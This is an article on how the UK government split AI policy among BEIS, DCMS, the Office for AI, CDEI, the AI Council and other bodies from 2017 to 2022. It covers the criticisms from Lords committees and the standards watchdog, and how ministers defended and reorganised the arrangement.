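# Criticisms of how the UK government coordinated AI policy across BEIS, DCMS and other bodies

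## Who was responsible for AI policy, 2017 to 2019

From 2018 to February 2023, two UK government departments shared responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) covered industry and science, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) covered data, telecoms and the internet. They jointly ran the Office for AI, a team of civil servants. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, handled the use of AI inside government. Several other bodies advised or did research. Parliamentary committees, a standards watchdog and think tanks objected to the arrangement, ministers defended it, and governments have since reorganised it twice.

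A secretary of state heads each department, sits in the Cabinet and answers to Parliament for what the department does. Junior ministers each take some of the department's subjects, and civil servants work under them. Parliament grants money to departments, so any team needs the backing of a department. A joint unit is a team that two departments staff and fund together. It has no minister of its own and no powers beyond those of the two departments. An advisory body has less power still, because ministers can reject its advice, unless an Act of Parliament gives it duties and powers, making it "statutory". If two departments disagree, officials can try to persuade them to agree, but only ministers can settle the matter. They often do so in a Cabinet committee, a standing group of ministers whose decisions bind all departments.

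AI is hard to place in this system because so many departments have a use for it. Software that reads medical scans concerns the health department, software that checks visa applications concerns the Home Office, and business ministers take an interest in the company that sells both. In the *AI Sector Deal*, an April 2018 agreement with companies and universities, the UK government promised to retrain up to 8,000 computer science teachers, pay for more doctoral students, extend fast broadband and put £93 million into robots for places such as mines and nuclear sites. It also pointed to a doubling of visas for exceptional talent, to 2,000 a year. No single department could have delivered all of this, so whoever led on AI would have had to spend much of their time asking other departments to act.

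### From the Hall-Pesenti review to the Sector Deal

BEIS and DCMS were both involved in AI policy from the beginning. In January 2017 the government named AI as a major opportunity in a consultation paper on BEIS's Industrial Strategy. In March it announced an independent review of the AI industry as part of DCMS's Digital Strategy. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentTech, led the review. The government published it on 15 October 2017 as *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* (UK government, 2017). According to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *AI in the UK* (2020), both departments had asked for the review.

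Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations, which appear in full in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017). Most concern data, skills and research. Hall and Pesenti proposed only one new national body, an AI Council that would "help coordinate and grow AI in the UK", and did not ask for an Office for AI or an ethics centre. They recommended that the Alan Turing Institute add AI to its research in data science and admit universities beyond its original five. They also wanted the institute to work with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, on a framework for explaining decisions that AI systems make. They wanted ministers to draw on the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office's team for online public services, when preparing the public sector for AI.

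In the Autumn Budget of November 2017, the chancellor set aside £75 million for AI and data, some of it for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The same month, the government made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" in the final Industrial Strategy. By January 2018, BEIS and DCMS were advertising for someone to run a joint Office for AI. The job paid £65,000 to £80,000 a year on a two-year contract and did not require expertise in AI, according to UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge*. The new head would set up the team and bring together the leaders of two existing directorates, Tech Policy in DCMS and Business Growth in BEIS.

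Greg Clark, the business secretary, and Matt Hancock, the digital secretary, announced the AI Sector Deal together on 26 April 2018 (UK government, 2018). Other industries, such as construction and car making, had similar deals. The AI deal was worth up to £0.95 billion, including up to £603 million in new money from government, industry and universities and up to £342 million from existing budgets.

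The deal also set out the institutions, but their roles overlapped. The UK government described the Office for AI as a "delivery body" that would lead oversight of the deal's implementation, while the AI Council would "oversee and drive" the same implementation. The Office would report to the Council and also act as its secretariat, so officials would prepare papers for the same Council that was meant to check their progress. Ministers would question the Office in "challenge sessions", and a separate Industrial Strategy team would press it on timetable and ambition. The government planned for the Office, the Council and an interim CDEI all to exist by the end of June 2018, and for the Council to have met by then.

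### The bodies and their remits

The AI Council first met on 9 September 2019, more than fourteen months later than planned, according to a letter from the science minister Amanda Solloway (2020) to the House of Lords. By then, five bodies had some part in AI policy.

| Body | Started | Task | Answered to | Powers | Money and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | 2018 | Deliver the Sector Deal, coordinate AI policy | BEIS and DCMS | None over other departments | Civil servants; a share of the two departments' budgets |
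| CDEI | November 2018 | Advise on the ethics and governance of data and AI | DCMS | Advice only | DCMS civil servants; £9 million announced in June 2018 |
| AI Council | 2019 | Advise government, promote AI and its adoption | BEIS and DCMS | Advice only | About 20 outside experts; the Office for AI as secretariat |
| Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | Research in data science and, later, AI | No department | Advice only | About £5 million a year in core public funding, according to Solloway |
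| GDS | 2011 | Digital services and AI use inside government | Cabinet Office | Standards for government's digital services | Cabinet Office civil servants |

CDEI had the most detailed founding document, the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), which Jeremy Wright, by then the digital secretary, issued on 20 November. It gave the centre three jobs: to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, to "agree and articulate best practice", and to advise ministers. The centre was not a regulator. The government promised to answer its substantive recommendations within six months and said its advice should be independent, but CDEI was formally a committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair, Roger Taylor, had to agree each year's work with the digital secretary and was accountable to the secretary for results.

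The government meant to put CDEI on a statutory footing later, and thought this was the best way to secure its credibility. The plan was soon delayed. On 5 February 2019, Taylor told MPs that Parliament had little time for new laws and that he hoped to deal with the matter early in 2020, according to Research Professional News (2019). At the same hearing he said the centre had £2.5 million for the next 12 months, according to the House of Commons transcript. This was small compared with the Sector Deal, but perhaps reasonable for a body that mostly wrote reports.

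In the Sector Deal, ministers described the AI Council as a group of leading figures "with ministerial representation" that would oversee the deal. The council that met in 2019 was instead a panel of outside experts who, according to the UK government's *AI Council*, represented only themselves. It had no statutory basis. Both secretaries of state confirmed the appointment of its chair, the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, who was to meet each of them once a year. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) lists members from organisations including DeepMind, Microsoft, Mastercard, Ocado and the BBC. It also lists the head of the Turing Institute and two members of CDEI's board, an overlap that Solloway presented as a means of coordination.

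The Turing Institute was the furthest from ministers. Five universities and a public research council had founded it, and eight more universities had joined by 2018. Beyond its core grant, it relied on money from partners and project funding. Solloway called its research "upstream" of CDEI, whose job was to turn such work into recommendations that departments could act on. The division was less clear in practice, because the institute also gave officials practical help and had set up a Public Policy Programme to do so in May 2018 (Alan Turing Institute, 2024).

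GDS was the only one of the five that worked mainly on government's own computers and websites. Its role in AI policy grew out of the Sector Deal, when the government commissioned it to review how far public bodies were adopting AI. Solloway later told the Lords that the Office for AI held the central expertise on AI policy, while GDS and the Cabinet Office were responsible for putting AI to use across government (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020).

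### How the Office for AI worked

The Office for AI listed an address in each of its two departments, 1 Victoria Street for BEIS and 100 Parliament Street for DCMS. The science minister George Freeman (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that it reported to directors in both departments and was accountable to both secretaries of state. He added that its budget would come out of "departmental business planning processes".

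Two directors, Gila Sacks of DCMS and Rannia Leontaridi of BEIS, spoke for the Office for AI at a conference in November 2019. The conference programme, Westminster eForum's *The UK’s artificial intelligence sector* (2019), lists the Office second in each of their titles, after a whole directorate: digital and technology policy for Sacks and business growth for Leontaridi. Sana Khareghani, a deputy director, headed the Office below them, according to CogX's profile *Sana Khareghani*. She ran it full time but was junior to two people who each had another job. Under those reporting lines, a significant proposal needed the agreement of two directors and two sets of ministers before it could leave the two departments.

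Ministers divided the public side of the work in the same way. When a House of Lords committee published a report on AI in 2018, the covering letter to the government's reply came from Sam Gyimah, the science minister, and Margot James, the digital minister (Gyimah and James, 2018). The reply itself, *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), went to Parliament in the name of the business secretary. It left the governance of AI policy to the standard Industrial Strategy structures for the time being, but allowed for changes once the AI Council and CDEI were running.

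Having two parent departments might have mattered less if the Office had held authority over other parts of government, but ministers described only a coordinating role. James told the Commons in January 2019 that its job was "to encourage strong dialogue between Departments" and the wider public sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2019). Solloway wrote the following year that it was there to "coordinate AI policy thinking across Government". NHSX, the health service's digital unit, for example, had its own AI Lab and by August 2020 was planning to award £140 million over three years to test AI in the NHS. The Office for AI could offer NHSX guidance and contacts, but if health ministers had wanted to spend the money in a way that conflicted with national AI policy, the Office would have had to persuade them or get its own secretaries of state to raise the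 matter in Cabinet.

### An example: ethical guidance for a hospital

The UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2019) was the obvious starting point for, say, a hospital manager in late 2019 who wanted official guidance on the ethical use of software to rank waiting-list patients by urgency. GDS and the Office for AI published the guide in June 2019, and the Turing Institute wrote the ethics part. James at DCMS, Chris Skidmore at BEIS and Oliver Dowden at the Cabinet Office put their names to it as ministers.

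Several bodies were issuing or working on guidance about AI and data ethics. DCMS issued a general framework for data ethics in 2018. The Office for AI and the World Economic Forum drafted guidelines on buying AI systems. In December 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute published draft guidance on explaining AI decisions, which Hall and Pesenti had asked for. The health service had a code of conduct for data-driven technology. CDEI was studying bias in algorithms, and its terms of reference included best practice. The AI Council was taking up the ethics of data sharing. Eventually there was enough guidance for officials to compile a directory, the UK government's *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape*, which listed who had issued each document and whom it was for.

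Critics have not always distinguished between two problems that could arise. One is divided responsibility, where two or more departments or ministers are responsible for the same policy. If DCMS had wanted the June guide to set strict conditions on the use of patients' data, and BEIS had feared these would drive small suppliers away, neither secretary of state could have overruled the other. The Cabinet Office also had a say. The guide would have been delayed until they agreed or a Cabinet committee decided for them. This would have happened even if CDEI, the AI Council and the Turing Institute had never existed.

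The Office for AI and CDEI had overlapping remits. The Office for AI listed "ethics, governance, future of work" among its concerns, according to a description preserved in IAB UK's *Office for Artificial Intelligence*. CDEI could have written its own guide to the ethical use of AI in hospitals within its terms of reference, leaving a hospital manager with two official guides and no way to tell which took precedence. Putting a single minister in charge would not have removed the overlap, because both bodies already answered to the digital secretary. Removing it would have required narrower remits or a merger of the two bodies, though a merger would not have resolved a dispute between BEIS and DCMS.

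The government saw the risk of overlap early. It used CDEI's founding document to tell the centre to set out how it would work with the Office for AI and the AI Council, and expected the centre's strategy by spring 2019. The bodies did not compete over the June guide, at least. According to Solloway, CDEI linked to the guide from its own material and cited it as among the best thinking available.

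## What committees found and how ministers replied, 2018 to 2021

The first parliamentary criticism came before most of the new bodies existed. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 13 peers chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018, ten days before the government announced the AI Sector Deal. The committee had little evidence beyond announcements and what ministers had told it. It praised the government's speed and enthusiasm, but doubted that anyone had worked out how the new bodies would fit together.

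The peers were particularly uneasy about CDEI. Matt Hancock of DCMS had told them that the centre would write an ethical framework, recommend policy changes, promote data standards, develop "data trusts" (arrangements for sharing data safely) and argue publicly for the technology's benefits. The peers thought this was a lot to ask of a new organisation, and Hancock himself said he did not want it to try to "boil the ocean". He had also said that the centre would not be a regulator, but had offered the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which is one, as a model. The peers warned the government not to create a regulator by accident.

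Nicola Perrin, a witness on health data, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies" and asked the peers for clarity instead of another proposal. She said this before the government announced the Office for AI, the AI Council or CDEI, so the problem had since grown. The peers agreed, and in an appendix they divided the work arising from their report among those three bodies and the Alan Turing Institute.

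Even so, the peers gave three jobs in that appendix to two bodies each. CDEI and the AI Council would both work on making AI systems intelligible, CDEI and the Office for AI would both work on access to public data, and the Office would write a national policy framework that the Council would oversee. The peers did separate some of the tasks. On intelligibility, for instance, CDEI would write guidance and the Council would help industry agree standards. But officials were unlikely to avoid overlap in practice if a committee trying to prevent it could not do so on a single page.

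The peers wanted the Office for AI to coordinate the other bodies, which would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. The Office would publish its own programme and report to Parliament each year. The peers also wanted the public to know whom to ask for authoritative advice, and where to complain about an AI system when the complaint was not about personal data. These proposals dealt with overlapping remits. Their one request about divided responsibility was that it be clear "who is responsible around the Cabinet table" for the framework and the policies in it. They did not say who would decide if the bodies failed to agree, and the Office had no power to force an agreement.

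### Doubts about the Turing Institute

Hall and Pesenti had recommended the Turing Institute as the national centre for AI research, and the government had accepted. When the peers asked Pesenti why, he said that Turing was one of the most recognised names in AI and that nobody was going to create a "Turing II". He added that people in industry doubted the institute's effectiveness and that it needed to "step up". David Barber, a fellow of the institute, said it was keen to do more on AI but could not easily do so with the money it had.

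Hancock gave a better reason for keeping the institute separate from CDEI. He wanted it to take sponsorship from companies and do research for them, and thought a body doing that should not also lead the thinking on ethics. Lord Henley, a business minister, was asked whether the institute had the capacity for its new role, and replied that when the future was so uncertain it was best to "let a thousand things bloom". This is a reasonable argument for experiment in research, but it is less convincing as a way of organising government, where somebody has to decide which approach a hospital or police force should follow.

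The peers believed the institute could do the job but said its new title must not be "simply a matter of rebranding". They asked the government to check the institute's funding and its reliance on staff seconded from universities, and suggested learning from Canada and Germany. Canada's Vector Institute had C$90 million from governments and C$80 million from companies, and the German centre had been running since 1988.

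### The June 2018 reply

The UK government answered the six recommendations on leadership and coordination together, in three paragraphs about the Turing Institute. Ministers said the institute agreed that coordination was vital and would support the Office for AI in providing it. They were looking at future funding, and the institute was moving its fellowships towards specific projects and hiring more of its own engineers and data scientists. This was a fair answer to the peers' doubts about the institute, but ministers did not say who was responsible in Cabinet, where people should take complaints, or whether the new bodies would agree their work every quarter.

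The government left nine recommendations involving CDEI wholly or partly unanswered, explaining that it was about to consult on the centre's role. These included the recommendation on coordination between the bodies but not the one on Cabinet responsibility, which a consultation on CDEI would not have settled. On annual reports to Parliament, ministers said the Office for AI's duties would depend on later decisions. They also wrote that the Office, the Council and CDEI would "collectively" ensure that the government met its goals for AI and data, which was largely the arrangement the peers had questioned.

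Ministers offered one new means of coordination, a Ministerial Working Group on Future Regulation, which would look for areas where the rules needed to change for technologies such as AI. When the Lords later asked whether the group still existed, Solloway replied that it had met in October 2018 and February 2019, but mentioned no later meeting. The group had led to a white paper in June 2019, which promised another new body, the Regulatory Horizons Council.

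### The standards watchdog and the case against a single regulator

The Committee on Standards in Public Life advises the prime minister on the ethical standards of people who hold public office or deliver public services. It considered AI from the point of view of public bodies, such as councils and police forces, that wanted to use the technology properly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (February 2020), the committee, chaired by Lord Evans, found three sets of ethical principles in circulation for public-sector AI. One came from the Turing Institute's part of the June 2019 guide, one from DCMS's data ethics framework and one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Public bodies could not easily tell how the three fitted together or which to follow. The committee asked the government to explain the standing of each and to make the June 2019 guide easier to use.

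The standards committee also found the oversight of public-sector AI incomplete, with "notable deficiencies" in the rules, according to Global Government Forum's *UK standards committee* (2020). It wanted government and regulators to build a coherent framework with clear legal limits, as Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog calls for guidance on governance and coherent regulatory framework* reported.

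The committee concluded that no new AI regulator was needed but that every existing regulator must adapt, according to a summary by the barristers' chambers 11KBW. CDEI would look for gaps and advise the regulators, and the committee wanted ministers to put the centre on a statutory footing so that it could do this independently.

The Lords had taken much the same view in 2018. Some of their witnesses, including the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, wanted a dedicated regulator or supervisor. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, another privacy campaign group, replied that a new regulator might overlap with many others and that it would be better to teach the existing ones about AI. The peers agreed that regulators who already knew a sector were best placed to judge what AI changed in it. This is a strong argument for anyone worried about too many bodies with similar jobs. A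 medical regulator would still have to approve diagnostic software if there were an AI regulator, so the developer would deal with two authorities instead of one. Critics could therefore want much better coordination, and even a single minister in charge of policy, while opposing a single regulator.

The government took 15 months to reply to the standards committee, probably in part because of the pandemic, and published its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021) on 19 May 2021. Matt Warman of DCMS presented it, although the government had told the Lords three months earlier that the Cabinet Office was responsible for the use of AI inside government. The committee later surveyed regulators and public bodies again. In August 2023, it said in its *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023)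 that further work might lead it to add to or change its 2020 recommendations.

### The hearing of 14 October 2020

Clement-Jones and several members of his old committee returned to the subject in October 2020 as guests of the Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up past inquiries. In the second of three sessions, according to the Liaison Committee, Lord St John of Bletso told the witnesses that the public saw no unified approach to AI across departments, and asked whether the bodies involved worked together effectively.

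Simon McDougall, deputy head of the ICO, answered "so far, so good". Roger Taylor, the chair of CDEI, listed the ICO, CDEI, the Office for AI, the AI Council and the Regulatory Horizons Council, and said they talked regularly and coordinated well. Both men were judging arrangements that included their own organisations. Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, left the question of central government to them. Her institute's research had found that departments were adopting principles and standards, but that local councils felt they lacked the support to put them into practice. Taylor agreed that practice varied widely across the public sector.

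Clement-Jones then asked where the Regulatory Horizons Council fitted in. Taylor said it looked at regulation in every industry, from 3D printing to genetic engineering, while CDEI looked at AI in particular, including how organisations governed themselves. He admitted "a very clear overlap" where AI and regulation met. He said the two bodies were coordinating to avoid duplicating or working against each other, and he was confident that this would work. Later he said there would be a real benefit in more coordination through national leadership and clear objectives, which suggests he was not fully content with the existing arrangements.

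The ministers came next, Solloway for BEIS and Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, for DCMS. With them was Lorna Gratton, the DCMS director who had replaced Gila Sacks in May as co-head of the Office for AI. Clement-Jones first asked whether the government was where it wanted to be on AI strategy. Solloway mentioned a general review of foreign and defence policy, a digital strategy, a research funding agency's AI strategy, a data strategy, a research road map and a forthcoming road map from the AI Council. "There are lots of strategies," she said, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee. She described the data strategy as recently published, but a few minutes later Dinenage, whose department was responsible for it, spoke of what it would contain "when it is published". The document was out for consultation, so both descriptions were defensible, but a company trying to plan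 around it might have been unsure of its status.

Baroness Rock asked how government used AI and who governed that use. Solloway gave the example of the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which had used AI to group garages by their patterns of vehicle testing. The agency had combined the results with disciplinary records to give every garage in Great Britain a risk score for fraud. She then produced a grid showing which part of government did what. She said she had asked for it "because I was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally".

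This remark is decent evidence that the system was hard to follow, but not that it led to bad decisions. Solloway was one of the two ministers speaking for the departments responsible for AI policy, and in August she had sent the Lords a long letter that explained, among other things, how the bodies coordinated. If she needed a chart, a small company or a hospital probably needed one more. However, ministers often use briefing notes, and preparing one showed that she took the question seriously.

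Dinenage said the grid seemed "quite complicated" but called the spread of responsibilities "a strength". She was in her sixth government department and had seen departments, and even teams within one department, work in isolation. As a health minister, she had inherited a draft strategy on carers that covered only the health department's concerns and left out carers in the welfare system and schoolchildren who cared for relatives. She brought in other departments, and seven ministers from seven departments signed the final version. She said spreading AI policy across departments would work in the same way, provided that they communicated and that "we all get on with each other, which luckily Amanda and I do".

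Rock asked whether there should be a minister for AI. Dinenage replied that if one person in one department was responsible for everything, "other government departments may slightly disengage". She said AI affected all departments, so they all needed to take responsibility for it. Clement-Jones called this "the most sophisticated argument against a single AI Minister" he had heard, and Dinenage said it came from bitter experience.

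Gratton offered a more modest defence. She said coordination across government was always a challenge, but the Office for AI had given officials a "focal point", so they knew where to go for advice. That is a real benefit, and one that a joint unit without powers can provide. But she found it slightly disappointing to hear that guidance on buying AI was not reaching local government. When asked whether central government was complying with the guidance, she said that remained to be seen.

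### "No Room for Complacency" and the reply

The Liaison Committee published its report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December 2020, after hearing nine witnesses, according to the law firm CMS. The committee commended the government for setting up "a considered range of bodies" to advise it on AI. The peers, who had worried in 2018 about the number of new bodies, now asked for better direction of the existing ones. Clement-Jones said coordination "must start at the top", according to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report*.

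The committee proposed a Cabinet committee rather than a minister for AI. The new committee's first task would be to commission and approve a five-year strategy, which would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient. The committee also proposed that the government appoint a Chief Data Officer to champion AI in public services and ensure that those services used public data safely.

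Dinenage and Solloway replied on 24 February 2021 in DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Lords did not debate the report until May 2022 (Hansard, 2022).

| Proposal of December 2020 | Government's answer of February 2021 |
|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee for AI policy and for the use of data and technology by national and local government | A national AI strategy, if adopted, would consider governance at Cabinet committee level |
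| A five-year AI strategy | Considering the AI Council's call for a national strategy |
| A review of existing bodies and their remits | No separate answer; a strategy would consider governance |
| A Chief Data Officer | Three other digital appointments; further changes to governance under consideration |
| CDEI to publish national standards for ethical AI | CDEI's future functions under consideration |
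| An ICO training course for regulators by July 2021 | A group of regulators would study what training was needed, which might lead to a course |

Ministers neither rejected nor plainly accepted any of these proposals. Some of this was ordinary caution, because the AI Council had only just called for a strategy and it would have been odd to announce how one would be run before announcing the strategy itself. The answer on training was also more substantial than it appears in the table. The Office for AI, CDEI and the ICO already sat on a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, and the ICO would chair a smaller group on the committee's proposals.

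The government gave a weaker answer on the Chief Data Officer. The committee had asked for one person with a defined duty to promote AI and guard the use of public data. The government pointed to Paul Willmott as chair of a new Central Digital and Data Office, Joanna Davinson as its executive director and Tom Read as head of GDS, but did not say which of them, if any, had that duty.

Ministers did, however, clearly confirm that responsibility was split between DCMS, BEIS and the Cabinet Office. They added that several departments, including education and local government, were responsible for planning for the effects of automation on jobs. The government argued that "shared responsibility across the whole of Government" allowed the benefits of AI to be realised widely, and gave NHSX as an example.

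### The argument against a single AI minister

Dinenage's answer to Rock and the February reply make up the most complete defence of the arrangement that ministers gave in these years. It can be set out as four claims:

1. AI affects the work of every department.
2. If one minister owns AI policy, other departments will treat it as somebody else's job.
3. If departments share ownership, they will stay engaged.
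4. Sharing works as long as the departments communicate and cooperate.

Nobody in the debate disputed that AI affects every department. The Lords wanted coordination for exactly that reason.

Dinenage's own example suggests that a single owner need not drive others away, though her claim is plausible and she had more experience of departments than most who comment on the matter. One department led the carers strategy and published it. The first draft was poor because that department had written it alone, and it improved when a minister there brought in six others. That minister made the difference because she had a clear duty to produce the strategy and then got her colleagues to sign it. A minister for AI could have done the same. Ministers also applied the argument inconsistently. They had made GDS, under one Cabinet Office minister, responsible for the use of AI inside government, and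 evidently did not expect every other department to lose interest as a result.

The claim that shared ownership led other departments to engage with AI policy was never tested, because neither the ministers nor their critics compared departments under different arrangements or counted how often other departments took part. Only DCMS and BEIS shared the ownership, so health, education and the Home Office had no more formal say than they would have had if one of the two had held all of it. NHSX was engaged, but it had its own AI Lab and its own money, and would have had both under a single AI minister. The evidence from the hearing is thin and mixed. Heads of the bodies said that they talked often, while Kind's research found that councils were struggling, though a change of ministers in Whitehall might not have helped a council short of staff.

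The weakest part of the arrangement is its reliance on everyone cooperating. Dinenage said that she and Solloway got on, but ministers and officials change jobs. Dinenage herself had worked in six departments, and Sacks had left the Office for AI that May to work on the pandemic. The arrangement needs a way to settle disagreements if the ministers' successors do not get on.

A Cabinet committee would have supplied one, and it would have answered most of Dinenage's objection. Every interested department could have had a seat and kept its own AI work while being bound by the committee's decisions. Because no single minister would have owned all AI policy, the others would not have had that reason to disengage. The committee would also have made her approach to the carers strategy a standing practice. Her argument against a minister for AI was therefore not a reason to reject the committee that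 the Lords proposed two months later, and the government did not use it as one.

There were other reasons to doubt the proposed Cabinet committee. It would have taken up ministers' time and could have done little if they rarely met; the working group on regulation had two recorded meetings. The committee would also have needed officials to prepare its papers, presumably from the Office for AI, which still answered to two departments. It would not have addressed overlap between CDEI and the Regulatory Horizons Council unless ministers chose to review the two bodies' remits, so the Lords made that review part of its first task.

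## New strategies and changing remits, 2021 to 2022

Amanda Solloway told the Lords in October 2020 that there were "lots of strategies", and more were already on the way. Between July 2020 and July 2022, the government and its advisers published at least ten documents with plans for AI. Some were only about AI, while others covered data, growth or innovation in general. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, wrote one of them.

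| Document | Published | Who led it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Strategy | November 2017 | BEIS | Replaced in March 2021 |
| R&D Roadmap | July 2020 | BEIS | The AI Council built on it in 2021 |
| National Data Strategy | September 2020 | DCMS | Still guiding policy in 2022 |
| AI Roadmap | January 2021 | AI Council | Ministers accepted its main request, a national strategy |
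| AI research paper | February 2021 | UKRI | Its idea of a research network survived |
| Plan for Growth | March 2021 | Treasury and No. 10 | Took over from the Industrial Strategy |
| Innovation Strategy | July 2021 | BEIS | The National AI Strategy built on it |
| National AI Strategy | September 2021 | BEIS and DCMS | One progress report, in July 2022 |
| Digital Strategy | June 2022 | DCMS | Followed the AI strategy by nine months |
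| Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | Ministry of Defence | Came out about six months late |
| AI Action Plan | July 2022 | BEIS and DCMS | No yearly updates, though ministers had promised them |

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, in *Jobs, growth and productivity after coronavirus* (2022), complained of "chop and change" in the government's plans for growth and said that such "churn" left businesses unable to plan. The committee was discussing the whole economy, but its criticism would also apply to AI policy if replacing one document with another changed the policy and not just the title.

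### The end of the Industrial Strategy

The biggest change came on 3 March 2021, when the government launched the Plan for Growth alongside the Budget. A committee of MPs was already holding an inquiry into the future of the Industrial Strategy, which BEIS had said it was refreshing. The day before the launch, the MPs had questioned members of the Industrial Strategy Council, the independent body that monitored the strategy. On 4 March, the committee's chair quoted the plan's promise of a "new framework" in a letter to the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, headed *Future of the UK's Industrial Strategy* (BEIS Committee, 2021).

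Kwarteng (2021) gave his reasons six days later in a letter to the manufacturers' group Make UK. He said that since 2017 the country had left the European Union, gone through a pandemic and passed a law to end its contribution to climate change by 2050. The government was therefore "transitioning" the Industrial Strategy into the new plan. Existing Sector Deals would continue, the Grand Challenges would "evolve", and the Industrial Strategy Council would close after one more report. These are fair reasons to revise a strategy, but they do not explain why the government needed to close the council that checked on it.

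Business groups and think tanks were blunter. The CBI's *Plan for Growth* (2021), a briefing from the employers' organisation, told members that the Industrial Strategy was "no more", that the Treasury and No. 10 now led instead of BEIS, and that the future of Sector Deals was uncertain. The Tony Blair Institute's *RIP Industrial Strategy* (2021) called the replacement "far looser", and a later piece from the institute described the government's Plan for Growth as largely targets and spending commitments without a clear strategy. Muhtar (2021), in *Can the UK learn from past failures*, a piece for a Cambridge policy institute, doubted that the new plan would work unless ministers learned from earlier failures. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, warned against reading too much into such events, which often come from "time-pressure and disorganisation" rather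 than ideology. All of them were discussing industrial policy in general, not the Office for AI, so their criticism applies to AI only to the extent that AI policy depended on the Industrial Strategy.

The Sector Deal depended on the Industrial Strategy more for structure than for money. Most of what the deal funded continued, and some of it grew. Solloway had told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that one of the deal's achievements was 2,500 places on courses that retrain graduates in AI and data science, with up to 1,000 scholarships. More than 1,200 students enrolled in the first year. After the Industrial Strategy ended, the government added up to 2,000 scholarships. It also kept the 16 doctoral training centres, announced another £117 million for them, and doubled the number of its most senior AI research fellowships.

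The programmes fared better than the Industrial Strategy arrangements that had governed AI policy, which now needed replacing. The Innovation Strategy made AI, previously a Grand Challenge, one of seven "technology families". Kwarteng said the government would draw on the Industrial Strategy Council's work on measures of success. In its final report, *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the council argued that the case for a long-term strategy was "stronger than ever".

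### One plan for AI

By then the UK AI Council had already asked for a separate AI strategy. In its *AI Roadmap*, council members and more than 100 other experts made 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and the use of AI. They wanted ministers to "double down" on existing investments, and pointed out that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to AI up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. They wrote that the government could not do everything at once and needed a national strategy to set priorities and a timetable.

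The council said less about who should be in charge, but it thought no one department should lead the use of AI in public services and suggested a chief information officer at the centre of government instead. This is close to Caroline Dinenage's view that departments should share ownership, but adds someone to give direction. The council, which itself advised the government, also proposed adding an "independent entity" to recommend the next steps in governing AI, although CDEI had already existed for more than two years to do much the same thing.

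The council shared some of the doubts about the Alan Turing Institute that the Lords had heard in 2018. It said that the institute's membership model shut out excellent research teams, and proposed making it the headquarters of a national network with secure long-term funding. A month later, UKRI's *Transforming our world with AI* also proposed a central organisation "building on the successes" of the institute. UKRI already had more than £1 billion invested in AI, about half of it in people and skills. By July 2022 it was increasing the institute's funding so that it could link up new research hubs. On the institute's role at least, three documents published within 18 months broadly agreed.

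The government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. In it, Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, by then the digital secretary, set out a ten-year plan to invest in AI, spread its use across the economy and govern it well. The strategy had 29 numbered actions, many with a rough deadline, and covered other departments' work on health, defence, skills and visas. Ministers made the Office for AI responsible for "overall delivery" and asked the AI Council to hold the government to account for the actions. Nine months earlier, the Lords had asked for a five-year strategy. This one covered twice that period, and the government's plans for AI were now in one document. Lord Clement-Jones later called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on".

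The strategy was still one of many government plans. Ministers listed eight others it was meant to support, on subjects from data to national resilience, and three of those did not yet exist. They said the government had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014 but, unlike in the Sector Deal, gave no total for future years. They repeated the £2.3 billion figure the following July, after ten months of new announcements.

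Ministers had said in February 2021 that a national strategy would consider governance at Cabinet committee level. The published strategy left BEIS and DCMS jointly in charge and relied on two new bodies, the National Science and Technology Council and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, for central leadership. The council was a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister, so it could in principle have settled a dispute between the two departments. But it covered all of science and technology, and the strategy did not make it responsible for AI disputes.

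Ministers were more open about regulators, accepting in the strategy that their remits overlapped, that this made it unclear who was responsible, and that some problems might fall outside every regulator's remit. They promised a white paper on whether to keep relying on existing regulators, add common rules for AI or remove some rules. Ten months later the government drew attention to a Turing Institute report that also found a need for more coordination between regulators.

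### Deadlines and measures

Ministers had promised a detailed plan for carrying out the strategy by the end of 2021. The UK government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022) came out on 18 July 2022. By then the Cabinet Office had published a standard for public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms, CDEI had published its road map for checking AI systems, DCMS had published a framework on making data available, and the Turing Institute was leading a pilot "AI Standards Hub". The plan named the department or body behind most items, which made it easier to see who was doing what than when Solloway needed a grid for this.

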